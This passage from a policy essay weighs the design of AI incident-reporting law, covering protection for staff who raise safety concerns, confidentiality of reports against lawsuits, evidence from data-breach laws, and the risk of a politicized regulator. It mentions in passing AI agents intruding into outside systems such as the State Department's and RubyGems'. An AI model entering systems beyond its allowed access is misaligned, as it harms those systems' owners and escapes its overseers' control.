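A statute could protect both. It could also require a developer to give written reasons for dismissing someone who had recently raised a safety concern, and to prove to a court or labor agency that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A company could still enforce its confidentiality rules, but it would be harder to use them as a pretext for retaliation. Legal protection will not persuade everyone to report concerns. Wei and Heim note that people fear being identified even when a reporting system is anonymous.

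In aviation, unions sit on the committees that review employees' reports. AI companies have almost no unions, so someone else would have to fill that role. The owners of systems that AI agents have entered are good candidates, because they want to know what happened and have no reason to hide it. The regulator could show the State Department or RubyGems the developer's account of an intrusion and ask for objections before closing the case. These owners could not help with failures that stay inside a company, but Mehta's response groups for those failures would include academics and experts from nonprofits. Such members would need access to the full reports and the right to record a public dissent if the regulator is too lenient.

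### Will penalties silence the people who know?

The more candid an incident report is, the more useful it is to someone suing the company. Hoefer notes that a good report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies may keep fewer records if they fear lawsuits. They also cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, argues that overly broad reporting duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily.

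The group's concern about minor anomalies is reasonable, because reports of them could swamp a regulator. But as in Kaplow and Shavell's model, heavy penalties for concealment encourage companies to report if discovery is likely enough. The law could also keep the report out of court while leaving the underlying logs available to victims, and punish a company that destroys those logs.

Evidence from data breaches suggests that compulsory reporting can work. A study by Kesari, described by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent. But companies also exploited vague rules. In states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. An AI law that required reports only of "significant" incidents would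 invite the same behavior unless it defined the word.

### Could the regulator abuse its power?

A regulator strong enough to block a dangerous model could also block a harmless one. An official might delay approval for a company whose chief executive had criticized the president, or demand changes to how a model answers political questions. *Beyond Training* warns that regulators may politicize incident reports where operators, regulators and investigators are not separate. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official designing the federal reporting process, said that without a clear framework, Congress could write a regulation that "could kill the industry," according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

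Anthropic's draft has the strongest protection against such abuse, because the government would have to persuade a court first. But proving a catastrophe is imminent would be very hard, especially when the developer holds most of the evidence. A less demanding rule would let the regulator block a model for ten days on stated safety grounds and require court approval for any extension.

The MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release carries a greater risk of abuse, because an official could block a model by not making a decision. A deadline would help, but Congress would have to choose what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would reward a developer for overwhelming the agency with paperwork, while automatic refusal would let officials punish a company through delay. Letting the developer ask a court to order a prompt decision avoids both problems.

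Political pressure remains a danger even if the regulator is weak. The Super Intelligence Force is already demanding incident reports without stating any penalty. A company would find it easier to challenge an official whose powers and limits are set by statute than one who relies on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the White House.
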